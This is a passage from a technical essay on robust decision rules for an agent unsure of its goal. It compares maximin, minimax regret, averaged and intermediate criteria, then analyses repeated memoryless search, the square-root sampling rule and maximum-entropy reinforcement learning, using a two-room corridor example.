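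Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, because it gives the most influence to the goals with the most at stake. If serving B could earn 10 instead of 0.2, the minimax-regret robot would go to B ten times in eleven, while the maximin robot would go to A equally often. If a designer lists a far-fetched goal with an enormous reward, that goal will probably dominate a minimax-regret policy.

Minimising the largest regret is the same as applying the maximin rule after subtracting each goal's best possible return $V_g^*$ from every policy's return under that goal. The minimax theorem therefore applies to regret as well, and the minimax-regret policy is a best reply to some prior. In the uneven corridor, that prior gives goal A a probability of 1/6, and it is also the least favourable prior for the maximin rule. Under this prior, going to either room gives an average return of 1/6, so every policy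 is a best reply and arguing about priors cannot settle which of the two rules to use here.

### Policy, adversarial reward, witness policy

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define minimax regret for an MDP whose reward function is only partly known. Let $d$ be the occupancy measure of the agent's policy, $r$ a reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions that fit what the designer knows. The definition has three steps:

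$$\begin{aligned}
R(d,r)&=\max_{d'}\; r\cdot d'-r\cdot d,\\
MR(d)&=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; R(d,r),\\
MMR&=\min_{d}\; MR(d).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r\cdot d$ is the return, the sum of rewards weighted by visiting frequencies. The first line gives the regret of one policy under one reward function. The second line gives the policy's maximum regret, when an adversary chooses the reward function. The third line gives the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

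The adversary's choice in the second line is the *adversarial reward*, and the best policy for that reward is the *witness policy*. Together they show where the agent's policy falls short. If the robot in the uneven corridor always goes to A, the adversarial reward is the one for goal B, the witness policy is going to B, and the regret is 0.2. If the largest regret of a policy is $\delta$, then no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ is true. A maximin policy instead guarantees a minimum return, but when that minimum is low, a designer cannot tell from it whether a better policy was available.

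### Why worst regret can be harder to compute

With a short list of goals, a known environment and permission to randomise, minimax regret is no harder than maximin. The designer first finds $V_g^*$ for each goal, which takes one ordinary planning problem per goal, and then solves a linear programme:

$$\min_{d,\,\delta}\ \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_g(s,a)\ \ge\ V_g^*-\delta\ \text{ for every goal } g,$$

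with the same constraints on the visiting frequencies $d$ as in the maximin programme. The only change is that each goal now has its own target. In the uneven corridor the constraints are $x\ge 1-\delta$ and $0.2(1-x)\ge 0.2-\delta$, which again give $x=5/6$.

The difficulty starts when the designer describes the candidates by constraints instead of a list, for example with lower and upper bounds on the reward for each state and action. Regan and Boutilier note that only the corners of the resulting region matter. But a problem with ten states and five actions has 50 unknown rewards, and bounding each one separately gives $2^{50}$ corners, more than a million billion.

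Maximin is still easy to compute in this setting. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the rewards, so a linear programme can find the worst reward function without listing the corners. Finding the largest regret is harder because the adversary must choose a reward function and a witness policy together, and the objective multiplies one by the other. The best possible return is a convex function of the rewards, and maximising a convex function over a region can require comparing many local maxima. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report that Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard for reward sets of this kind. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

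Regan and Boutilier avoid handling every corner by generating constraints only as they need them. Their algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of pairs of a reward function and its witness policy. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the largest regret and adds it to the list, stopping when the search finds nothing worse. The method resembles the double oracle of McMahan and colleagues, but the adversary's search is an integer programme with one yes-or-no variable per state and action. They found exact solutions feasible only for small problems. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the regret shrank quickly at first, so stopping early gave a usable answer. Allowing fractions in place of the yes-or-no variables made the search much faster, with an average error in the minimax regret well under 10%.

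They also compared the two rules in experiments where the agent narrowed down the reward by asking questions. They judged each policy by its shortfall under the true reward, which the agent did not know. The minimax-regret policies did much better than the maximin policies. Part of this advantage came from better questions, so the experiments do not measure the effect of the decision rule alone.

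Oh and Kim instead use the fact that a minimax-regret policy can be built by mixing only policies that are optimal for at least one candidate reward. These policies divide the space of rewards into regions, one for each policy, and the algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has found every such policy. This takes time proportional to the number of these policies, and in their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method. The number of policies can be very large, so the problem remains hard.

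Planners usually solve ordinary problems by working backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier warn that doing this with regret would give the adversary too much power, because it could choose a different reward function at each step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), prove a recursion that shows when the approach works. They define the gap of an action as the amount the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a policy in a given state is then the average gap of its next action plus the expected regret from the state that follows. This gives an exact planning method when the uncertainty at each state is independent of the uncertainty at the others. A hidden goal breaks this condition, because if the person is in B, room A is worthless and room B is valuable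 in the same episode. For such linked uncertainty, the method becomes an approximation that plans several steps together.

### Preparing several policies, or leaving some choices open

In 2026, Lutz and colleagues proved that when an agent must choose one action in each state and cannot randomise, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidate MDPs. In their proof, each state stands for a variable in a logical formula, the action chosen there makes the variable true or false, and each candidate MDP stands for one clause. A policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true. The proof relies on candidates with different transitions, so it does not directly cover a robot that knows its surroundings and is unsure only of its goal.

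Their algorithm, KAPS, searches through partly specified policies and discards any group whose regret must exceed that of the best policy found so far. With a limit of five minutes, it found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 test problems and proved its answer optimal on nine. On the other two, an older exact method beat it by 0.01, but that method proved optimality on only three problems. Lutz and colleagues also measured the worst regret of a policy planned for the average of the candidate MDPs. It was 0.58 on a small disaster-rescue problem, where the optimum is 0.34, and 35.4 on a taxi problem, where the optimum is 12.5. On a machine-maintenance problem, where the candidates differ only in their costs, averaging did nearly as well as the optimum, with a regret of 580 against 555. This case is the closest to a hidden goal, and it suggests that the average policy, which takes less computation,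 is worth checking before computing an exact solution.

KAPS can also prepare several policies in advance, for settings where the true candidate becomes known just before the agent acts. For example, a rescue team might train for two plans and pick one after inspecting the site. In all of the tests, the largest fall in regret came from adding a second policy, which eliminated regret in two of the six kinds of problem. In the corridor, a robot with one policy for going to A and another for going to B would have zero regret, but only if someone told it the goal before it left.

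Engelen and colleagues study a similar set of policies for an agent that has to work out by trial which one suits its surroundings. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and the chance of failure is the squared distance between the slip and the chosen setting. With settings in steps of one eighth, the best single setting has a worst regret of 1/4, which a set of three can reduce to 1/16 and a set of five to 1/64. In their larger simulations, adding a second policy cut the worst sampled regret from 0.126 to 0.017 on a drone task and from 14.28 to 3.86 on a data-centre cooling task. The proportional reductions are large, but the original regrets were already small compared with the maximum returns of 100 on the drone task and 2,080 on the cooling task. These figures also apply only if the agent uses the best policy in the set. With ten policies on the cooling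 task, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 iterations, although the policy they recommended was by then nearly as good.

A designer can also set a limit on regret and leave open as many choices as the limit allows. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, recommend a set of actions in each state, chosen so that a person who picks freely from these sets at every step never loses more than a fixed amount compared with the best policy, whichever candidate model is true. Checking this exactly requires searching for a model that breaks the limit, which they prove is NP-hard even if each set contains one action and the rewards are known. Their method therefore relies on upper bounds for the loss.

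They applied it to blood-pressure treatment with uncertain forecasts of patients' blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit on losses was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), or about eleven days in full health. Their sample, scaled up with survey weights, represented 32.0 million American adults with more than one permissible treatment. For 93.6% of these adults, the method could offer alternatives and guarantee that losses stayed within the limit under every forecast. Plans built in the same way from only the most likely forecast met the limit for 0.2% of them. Among those whose plans exceeded the limit, the typical worst loss was 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit.

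No plan could meet the limit for another 3.4% of people. Most of them had a low predicted risk of heart attack and stroke, and their forecasts differed on whether they needed a few drugs or many. These results come from a model of patients' health, not a trial, but they show that one plan can often be nearly optimal under many possible models, and that planners have to look for it deliberately. Setting a limit also reveals when no acceptable compromise exists, whereas a minimax-regret policy always exists, however large its regret.

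### Objections to the worst-case rules

A long-standing complaint about minimax regret is that adding an option the agent never uses can reverse how the rule ranks the others. Suppose the original corridor has its waiting point, but room B is locked. The best possible return under goal B is then 0.6, from waiting. If the robot goes to A with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits, its regret is 0.24 under either goal. If it always waits, its regret is 0.4 under goal A, so the minimax-regret rule favours the mixture. Unlocking room B raises the best possible return under goal B to 1. The mixture's regret under goal B rises to 0.64, while always waiting has a regret of 0.4 under both goals. The rule now favours always waiting, even though the robot never enters room B under either policy.

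The statistician Herman Chernoff pressed this objection in the early 1950s. *Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, systematically compared rules for decisions without probabilities by the axioms they satisfy. The post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces one line of these axioms to a discussion paper by Chernoff and another to Milnor.

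A defender of regret can reply that the unlocked door is relevant because it changes what the robot could have done for a person in B, and regret measures how far the robot fell short of that. This reply is reasonable if the designer cares about missed opportunities. But the designer must then be careful about which policies count as possible, because including one that the agent could never carry out can change what the agent does. A designer who dislikes the reversal can instead fix a target return for each goal in advance and minimise the largest shortfall from those targets, so that adding new options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones.

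The maximin rule avoids this problem because a policy's worst return does not depend on the alternatives. But it fails another, equally natural test. Suppose the robot in the uneven corridor receives an extra 1 under goal B whatever it does. The bonus gives no reason to prefer either room, yet it changes the maximin policy from going to A one time in six to always going to A, because goal A is now the worst case for every policy. The minimax-regret policy does not change, and the average-goal policy passes both tests.

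Averaging has its own weakness when the designer has no prior and weights every candidate equally, because listing a goal twice can change the plan. With goals A and B in the corridor, equal weights make the robot wait at M, which averages 0.6. If the designer lists goal B twice under slightly different descriptions, B's total weight rises to two thirds and the robot goes to B. Duplicates don't affect either worst-case rule.

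A more practical objection is that both worst-case rules ignore probabilities. In the corridor, the robot waits at M whether goal B has a probability of one in ten or one in a million, and in the second case waiting lowers its average return by nearly 0.4 per run. The usual reply is that these rules are meant for designers who have no probabilities they trust, but even such designers use probabilities informally when they decide which goals to list. A small difference in how likely a goal seems can then determine whether it has full influence over the policy or none. Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* makes the related criticism that worst-case planning can perform only moderately well under all the candidates, and that its result depends heavily on a candidate set that designers often choose ad hoc.

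Finally, the rules compare returns under different goals, so the returns must be on a common scale. In the uneven corridor, the 0.2 might mean that a person in B benefits only a little from a visit, or it might only mean that whoever wrote the reward function for goal B used larger units. In the second case, the designer should multiply the returns under goal B by five, and both worst-case rules would then make the robot toss a fair coin. The average-goal rule also depends on scale, since multiplying all the returns under a goal by five has the same effect as making that goal five times as likely relative to the others.

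Dividing each return by the best possible return under its goal treats every goal as equally important. A goal under which the robot can earn at most 0.001 would count as much as one under which it can earn 1, and an unattainable goal would require dividing by zero. The designer has to judge how much success under one goal is worth compared with success under another. Maximin requires the most judgement because the designer must also decide which return under one goal is as bad as a given return under another, whereas regret and averages depend only on differences between returns.

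### Between the average and the worst case

Most designers know something about the probabilities without trusting them completely. The simplest compromise is to score each policy by a weighted sum of its average and worst returns:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_g p(g)\,V_g(\pi)+\lambda\min_g V_g(\pi).$$

In the corridor with the waiting point and a prior of 0.9 for goal A, going to A scores $0.9(1-\lambda)$ and waiting scores 0.6. The robot goes to A if the weight $\lambda$ on the worst case is below 1/3, and waits at M if it is above. For a short list of goals, the designer can find the best policy by changing the objective of the maximin linear programme to this weighted sum.

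Xu and Mannor solve a version that replaces the average with the return under a single best-guess reward function. Their method computes the best policies for all weights in one pass, so the designer can see the whole trade-off before choosing. In their example, a machine becomes more expensive to run as it ages, and the operator must decide when to replace it. Moving all the weight to the worst case raises the best-guess cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and lowers the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7. The method assumes that the reward in each state varies independently of the others. Xu and Mannor also show that if the transitions are uncertain as well, the best policy may have to depend on how the agent reached its current state, which makes the problem much harder.

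Another approach replaces the single prior with a set of priors, usually written $\Gamma$. The *gamma-minimax* rule chooses the policy whose average return is highest under the least favourable prior in the set:

$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\Gamma}\sum_g p(g)\,V_g(\pi).$$

If $\Gamma$ contains one prior, this is the average-goal rule, and if it contains every possible prior, it is the maximin rule. A designer who is sure only that the probability of goal A is between 0.7 and 0.95 should send the robot to A, which earns at least 0.7 on average. If the range starts at 0.5, waiting at M is better. The rule is easy to apply when $\Gamma$ has few extreme points, because the linear programme can use the mean reward under each extreme prior in place of the reward for each candidate goal.

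The weighted sum is a special case of the gamma-minimax rule, in which the designer puts a weight of $1-\lambda$ on the stated prior and lets an adversary choose the rest. At $\lambda=1/3$, the adversary can lower the probability of goal A from 0.9 to 0.6, where waiting becomes as good as going to A. So $\lambda$ can be read as the share of the prior that the designer does not trust.

*Conditional value at risk* keeps the prior but averages the return over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If the robot goes to A, the worst 10% of outcomes return 0 and the rest return 1. For $\alpha=0.2$, half of the worst 20% are failures, so the mean is 0.5, and waiting is better because it returns 0.6 for certain. For $\alpha=0.5$, the mean is 0.8, so going to A is better. The two choices tie at $\alpha=1/4$. At $\alpha=1$ the measure is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero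 it becomes the worst-case return.

This too amounts to planning against an adversary who can change the prior, but who can multiply the probability of any goal by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1/4$ the adversary can raise the probability of goal B from 0.1 to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for goal A. A goal with a prior probability of one in a million can reach only four in a million, so it has almost no influence, while under the maximin rule it could determine the whole policy.

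The designer must also decide whether the measure covers single runs or, as in the maximin rule, the expected return under each goal. A coin toss between the two rooms doesn't protect against a bad single run, because the agent can still pick the wrong room, but its expected return isn't bad under either goal. A person waiting in the room the agent didn't pick would care about the single run.

A related family of rules uses a percentile instead of a mean. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, look for policies that reach a high return with a stated probability over the uncertain parameters. Under such a rule, the robot goes to A if the designer asks for 90% confidence and waits at M if the designer asks for 95%. A disaster in the remaining cases counts the same as a small loss. Delage and Mannor find that some versions of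 the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable, depending on the form of the uncertainty.

All of these compromises can use regret in place of return, and the choice still affects what the robot does. In the uneven corridor, with a prior of 0.9 for goal A, the robot always goes to A until the weight on the worst case exceeds about 0.81. Beyond that point, it goes to A one time in six if the worst case is its lowest return, and five times in six if the worst case is its largest regret.

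## Searching for a hidden goal over repeated attempts

So far the robot has had one attempt. If it can try again after finding the wrong room empty, the relevant measure is how long the search takes. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, and Eysenbach and Levine both study this problem. The person stays in the same room throughout, each episode ends in one room, and the search stops when the robot finds the person. The robot follows the same policy in every episode, so it doesn't remember which rooms it has already tried. Dropping this last assumption changes most of the results.

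The waiting point M is no use here, because a robot at M never finds anyone and so wastes the episode.

### How long the search takes

Suppose each episode ends at the true goal with probability $q$, and let $w$ be the expected number of episodes until that happens. The robot always uses one episode, and with probability $1-q$ it is then back where it started. So $w=1+(1-q)w$, which gives

$$w=\frac{1}{q}.$$

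A robot that reaches the right room one time in four needs four episodes on average. With several candidate goals, $q_g$ is the probability that an episode ends at goal $g$, and the average wait under the prior is

$$\sum_g \frac{p(g)}{q_g},\qquad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

Eysenbach and Levine call this quantity the regret, since every failed episode counts as a loss of 1 compared with a robot that knew the goal. Strictly, the regret is one less than the wait, because the last episode succeeds. The difference is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

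Always going to A, the average-goal policy for a single attempt, is the worst policy over repeated attempts. The person is in B with probability 0.1, and in that case the robot never reaches them, so the average wait is infinite. It would still be infinite if that probability were one in a million.

### The square-root rule

To find the best probabilities, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that they sum to 1:

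$$L=\sum_g \frac{p(g)}{q_g}+\lambda\Big(\sum_g q_g-1\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_g}=-\frac{p(g)}{q_g^2}+\lambda=0.$$

So $q_g=\sqrt{p(g)/\lambda}$, and choosing $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$q_g=\frac{\sqrt{p(g)}}{\sum_{h}\sqrt{p(h)}},\qquad \text{average wait}=\Big(\sum_g\sqrt{p(g)}\Big)^2.$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) derive the same rule without calculus, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

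The square root comes from balancing the benefit of trying each goal more often. Adding a small probability $\varepsilon$ to $q_g$ shortens the wait by about $\varepsilon/q_g^2$ if $g$ is the true goal, which has probability $p(g)$, so the expected wait falls by about $\varepsilon p(g)/q_g^2$. If $p(g)/q_g^2$ were larger for one goal than for another, the robot could shorten its expected wait by moving probability from the second goal to the first. These ratios are therefore equal under the best policy, which makes $q_g$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$.

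In the corridor, the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1.

| Policy in every episode | Chance of trying A | Expected attempts if the goal is A | Expected attempts if the goal is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try A | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Match the prior | 0.9 | 1.11 | 10 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 0.75 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

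For any prior, matching the prior does no better on average than ignoring it and choosing goals uniformly at random. If $q_g=p(g)$, every term in the sum is 1, so the average wait is the number of goals.

The best policy is now random even for a designer who trusts the prior completely. This is because the average wait is convex in the visiting frequencies, whereas the average return is linear. Taking probability away from a goal that the robot already rarely visits lengthens the wait for that goal far more than it shortens the wait for the other. The robot also has to make a new random choice in each episode. If it tosses a coin once and then keeps returning to the same room, its chance of reaching each room is still one half, but its expected wait is infinite.

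The rule protects against unlikely goals while adding little to the average wait. If B has a probability of one in a million, the robot tries it about once in a thousand episodes. The average wait is then 1.002 episodes, and a person who is in B waits about a thousand. If the robot matched the prior instead, that person would wait about a million.

A confident but mistaken prior can make the search longer than choosing by coin toss. If the true probability of A is $t$, the robot that tries A three times in four waits $4-\tfrac{8}{3}t$ episodes on average. This is less than the coin toss's average of 2 episodes only when $t$ is above 0.75. At $t=0.5$, the robot waits 2.67 episodes, a third longer than with the coin toss.

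### When nobody knows the prior

A designer with no prior can choose the policy with the shortest expected wait under the worst goal. Gupta and colleagues prove that this is the uniform policy, which ends at each candidate goal equally often. With $N$ goals, the uniform policy has $q_g=1/N$, so the expected wait is $N$ whichever goal is true. Under any other policy, at least one goal has a probability below $1/N$, because the probabilities sum to 1. If that goal is the true one, the expected wait is longer than $N$.

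The result also follows from the square-root rule. The adversary chooses the prior under which the best policy waits longest, so it maximises $(\sum_g\sqrt{p(g)})^2$. The maximum is $N$, at the uniform prior, which is therefore least favourable. The square-root rule gives the uniform policy as the unique best reply to this prior, so the ties that caused trouble with a single attempt do not arise.

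In the corridor, switching from the square-root rule to the uniform policy cuts the worst expected wait from 4 to 2 but raises the average from 1.6 to 2 if the prior of 0.9 is right. Both policies hedge in a sense, since they visit B more often than in proportion to its probability.

### When the number of attempts is limited

An infinite wait is a severe penalty, and it depends on the robot being allowed to search forever. If the person will leave after $n$ attempts, the designer might care instead about the chance of finding them in time. A robot without memory finds goal $g$ within $n$ attempts with probability $1-(1-q_g)^n$. For two rooms and $n\ge2$, maximising the average of this gives

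$$\frac{q_A}{q_B}=\left(\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

With one attempt, the robot should always go to A, as before. With two, its choice probabilities should match the prior. With three, it should try A 75% of the time, the same as under the square-root rule. As the number of allowed attempts rises further, the best policy approaches a coin toss, and with eleven the robot tries A about 55% of the time. The worst-case policy is a coin toss for every value of $n$.

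A similar disagreement arose over airport screening. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report that several researchers, notably the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, thought it made little sense to minimise the average number of checks when officers could make only a fixed number. They proposed instead minimising the chance that a terrorist gets through undetected.

### What memory is worth

All these policies sometimes send the robot back to a room it has just found empty. A robot that remembers its failures would try A and then B. It would need one attempt if the person is in A and two if they are in B, for an average of 1.1. Both the average and the worst case are better than under the square-root rule. If the robot chooses the order by tossing a coin, the expected number of attempts is 1.5 for either goal, which is the lowest worst-case expectation it can achieve.

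With memory, the average-goal policy is deterministic again. The robot tries the goals from most to least likely, because trying a less likely goal before a more likely one would increase the average number of attempts. The worst-case policy still has to be random, because an adversary who knew the order would put the person in the last place the robot searches. With $N$ goals, a random order takes $(N+1)/2$ attempts on average, whichever goal is true. No searcher can guarantee a lower average, since every order averages $(N+1)/2$ when all the goals are equally likely. Memory roughly halves the uniform policy's worst-case wait of $N$.

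Its effect on the average wait can be larger, but there is a limit. Information theorists have studied the same problem as a guessing game, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks "is it this one?" until the answer is yes. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits Rajesh Sundaresan with the square-root rule for a guesser who forgets earlier guesses. It writes the minimum average as the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order one half, a measure of how spread out the prior is, and this equals $(\sum_g\sqrt{p(g)})^2$. *A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning* (2019) gives Erdal Arıkan's lower bound for a guesser who never repeats a guess. Combining the two shows that memory can shorten the average wait by at most a factor of

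$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N.$$

This is 1.5 for two goals, where the actual ratio in the corridor is $1.6/1.1\approx1.45$. For a million goals it is only about 14.

Some priors reach the limit. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the $n$th most likely has a probability proportional to $1/n^2$. Searching in order of probability takes 4.6 attempts on average, while the square-root rule takes 34, or 7.5 times as many. Sampling candidates in proportion to the prior takes 1,000. The square-root rule therefore gives most of the benefit of knowing the prior, but a searcher who can keep a list of the candidates already tried would do better to search in order.

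An ordered list of goals to check matters more than a record of past results. Hoogstrate and Klaassen compare 16 versions of the search problem and find that remembering past checks makes no difference if checks are reliable and the searcher controls the order. The searcher only has to track its position in the list, and a 20-bit counter is enough to do this for a million goals.

### When an agent might have no memory

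The memoryless assumption needs a reason, because keeping a list of failed attempts takes little memory. Eysenbach and Levine concede that the assumption is strong, but defend it as realistic where failing at one task gives no information about which task is the true one. This can't be quite right in their own setting, where a failed attempt at A shows that the goal is not A. With thousands of equally likely candidates, one failure gives very little information, but a thousand failures give a lot. Their physician example also fits badly, because a physician following the square-root rule would sometimes prescribe last week's failed drug again.

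Security screening provides better examples. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a population with one malfeasor and a prior probability for each person. An all-powerful authority could line everyone up and check them in order of suspicion. Press assumes that society can't or won't do this, and that checkpoints instead select people at random as they pass, so officers may check the same person many times. The best selection probabilities then follow the square-root rule. Selecting people in proportion to their prior probability takes as many checks on average as selecting them uniformly, because officers keep rechecking the same innocent people with high priors. Press therefore argues that such profiling is inefficient even if the priors are accurate, apart from any social policy objections.

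Press also compares the square-root rule with the ordered search under different priors. When everyone is equally likely, the square-root rule takes about twice as many checks. When the probabilities fall as a power of a person's rank, the ratio of checks between the two methods hardly depends on population size, except when the power is close to 2, as it is in the example with 1,000 candidates.

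Whether a searcher can keep a list often depends on practical details. Hoogstrate and Klaassen describe customs officers looking for one suspicious container among 5,000 on a ship. The officers can go through the containers in order if they can unload them all onto the dock, but they can't choose the order if they can only decide whether to open each one as it comes off the ship. In another example, police units looking for a robber's red getaway car have to communicate to avoid repeating each other's checks. Robots that search separately would have the same problem if they couldn't tell each other which rooms are empty.

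Memory is also less valuable when checks are unreliable, because even the best search has to look in the same places again. Suppose the robot notices the person with probability $s$ when it looks in the right room. The best search then always picks the room with the highest chance of success on the next look, which is proportional to $p_g(1-s)^{m_g}s$, where $m_g$ is the number of failed looks in room $g$ so far. With $s=0.5$ in the corridor, the robot looks in A four times, then in B, and alternates from there. It takes 2.61 attempts on average, compared with 3.2 for the square-root rule, so the ratio falls from 1.45 to 1.22. Press finds the same pattern in calculations with 1,000 candidates.

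Hoogstrate and Klaassen conclude that memory doesn't help when checks are unreliable and the searcher can't control their order. This holds in their model because they keep the selection probabilities fixed. A searcher who could lower the probability of selecting a place after each failed look there would do better.

Learning agents can also act as if they had forgotten their failed episodes, even when they store every one. Many of these agents learn by policy gradients, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Gupta and colleagues point out that if the reward is zero until the agent finds the goal, the gradient is zero too, so the agent doesn't change its policy after a failure.

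More generally, *Why Be Random?* argues that access to randomness provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if the agent is otherwise ideal. The paper gives only one other compelling reason to randomise, which is that the best option the agent knows of happens to involve randomness.

The square-root rule is meant for cases where the agent forgets its earlier attempts and the goal also stays in the same place. Suppose instead that the person moves between episodes and is in A with probability 0.9 each time, regardless of what happened before. Even for an agent with no memory, always trying A then takes $1/0.9\approx1.11$ attempts on average, while the square-root rule succeeds in 70% of episodes and takes 1.43.

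### The meta-POMDP

Eysenbach and Levine extend the search from rooms to trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In their *meta-POMDP*, each step is a full episode of the original MDP. The agent has a prior over which trajectory is the hidden target, and it keeps trying until it reproduces that target, receiving a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Reaching a goal state is the special case in which only the last state and action matter. The derivation is the same as for the corridor, so the best policy produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the square root of its prior probability.

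They then show how to get this policy from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for its return. If the agent makes a single choice, this method maximises

$$\sum_g q_g r_g-\sum_g q_g\log q_g,$$

and the solution is to choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{r_g}$. Setting the reward to $r_g=\tfrac12\log p(g)$ turns this into $\sqrt{p(g)}$. In the corridor the rewards would be about −0.05 for A and −1.15 for B, which again makes the robot try A three times in four. For goal-reaching problems with longer episodes, the agent receives this reward at the last step.

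Both the reward and the weight on randomness have to be right. Suppose a designer uses the mean rewards from the one-attempt problem, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and adds the entropy bonus. With the bonus at full weight, the robot tries A 69% of the time, and the average wait is 1.63, close to the best possible. If the designer multiplies the bonus by 0.1, the robot tries B about once in 3,000 episodes, and the average wait rises to about 299.

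Eysenbach and Levine suggest that maximum-entropy methods may work well in practice because, whatever the reward, the resulting policy minimises regret in *some* meta-POMDP. That is true, but it is a weak explanation, because the existence of a prior that makes a policy optimal is no reason to think the real prior resembles it. In the corridor, any policy that sometimes tries each room is optimal for the prior proportional to the squares of the policy's probabilities. For example, a robot that tries A 90% of the time is optimal if A's prior probability is about 0.99.

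### When the agent cannot reach goals as often as it should

The equivalence also assumes that some policy produces the required distribution over outcomes. Eysenbach and Levine prove that one exists if, for every possible goal, the agent has a policy that reaches it with certainty at the last step. The agent can then draw a goal at the start of each episode and follow the policy for that goal. Eysenbach and Levine cite a theorem by Brian Ziebart to show that a policy that depends only on the current state can produce the same distribution.

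This condition fails if the door to room B sticks and the robot gets in only one time in nine. Even if it always aims for B, it will end up there in only about a ninth of its episodes, and the square-root rule requires a quarter. Hoogstrate and Klaassen's result for unreliable checks covers this case. If an attempt at goal $g$ succeeds with probability $s_g$, the robot should aim for it with a probability proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)/s_g}$. The ratio $p(g)/s_g$ is 0.9 for both rooms, so the robot should aim for each equally often. Its average wait is then 3.6 episodes, compared with 4.8 if it aims for A three times in four. Press admits that spending more effort where success is harder may seem counter-intuitive, and contrasts it with the proverbial search under the lamppost.

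The uniform policy needs the same condition. With the sticking door, the robot must aim for B nine times in ten to make the expected wait the same for both goals, 10 episodes. But even a robot that knew the person was in B would need nine episodes on average, so the number of extra episodes is a fairer measure. Aiming for B three times in four minimizes the largest expected number of extra episodes. The expected waits are then 4 episodes for A and 12 for B, each 3 more than if the robot knew the goal. As in the uneven corridor, the maximin rule gives more weight to the harder goal than minimax regret does.

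One episode can also pass through several possible goals. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) count an attempt as successful if the agent reaches the goal at any time in the episode. The probability of this is at least as high as the probability that the agent is at the goal at one randomly chosen moment, so one divided by the latter is an upper bound on the expected number of episodes needed to reach the goal. Spending time at exact goal states in proportion to the square root of their prior probability minimises this bound, but the bound may be far above the actual number. An agent that could visit all 100 rooms in a 100-step episode would find the person in its first episode, while the bound would be 100 episodes.

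### Two experiments

Eysenbach and Levine tested their result on bandits with five arms, one of which was the hidden target. For each of ten problems, they drew a prior over the arms uniformly at random. When the agent pulled an arm, it observed a reward equal to half the logarithm of that arm's prior probability, plus random noise. The agent estimated each arm's reward and chose each arm with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. As the agent learned, the ratio of this policy's regret to the lowest possible regret for the same prior approached 1.

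This confirms the algebra, but it is a limited test. The rewards already contained the prior in exactly the form the theory requires, so the agent only had to estimate five numbers. It also had little room to improve, because for priors drawn this way the best memoryless policy takes 4.14 episodes on average to find the goal, compared with 5 for the agent's initial uniform policy. The experiment had no long episodes, so it couldn't show whether a trained agent would come close to the required distribution over distant goals.

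An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that this can be difficult. They placed an agent at the centre of several long hallways, with a target distribution that gave equal probability to the end of each one. Soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, rarely explored more than 20% of the hallways to the end, while their method consistently explored about 60%. Their method rewards the agent for entering states it has visited less often than the target distribution requires, which spreads out the places the agent visits and not just its actions. It also keeps the policies from earlier rounds of training and picks one at random at the start of each episode, which provides the fresh draw that a memoryless search needs.

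## What random behaviour protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produced the square-root rule only when the designer chose a special reward, but its link to worst-case planning holds for any reward. Adding a bonus for randomness has the same effect as planning against an adversary who picks the worst reward from a certain set. How much this helps with a hidden goal depends on which rewards are in that set.

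Over a whole episode, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the policy always takes the same action in state $s$, and highest if every action is equally likely. The weight $\alpha$, often called the temperature, sets how much reward each unit of entropy is worth. Below, $\alpha = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

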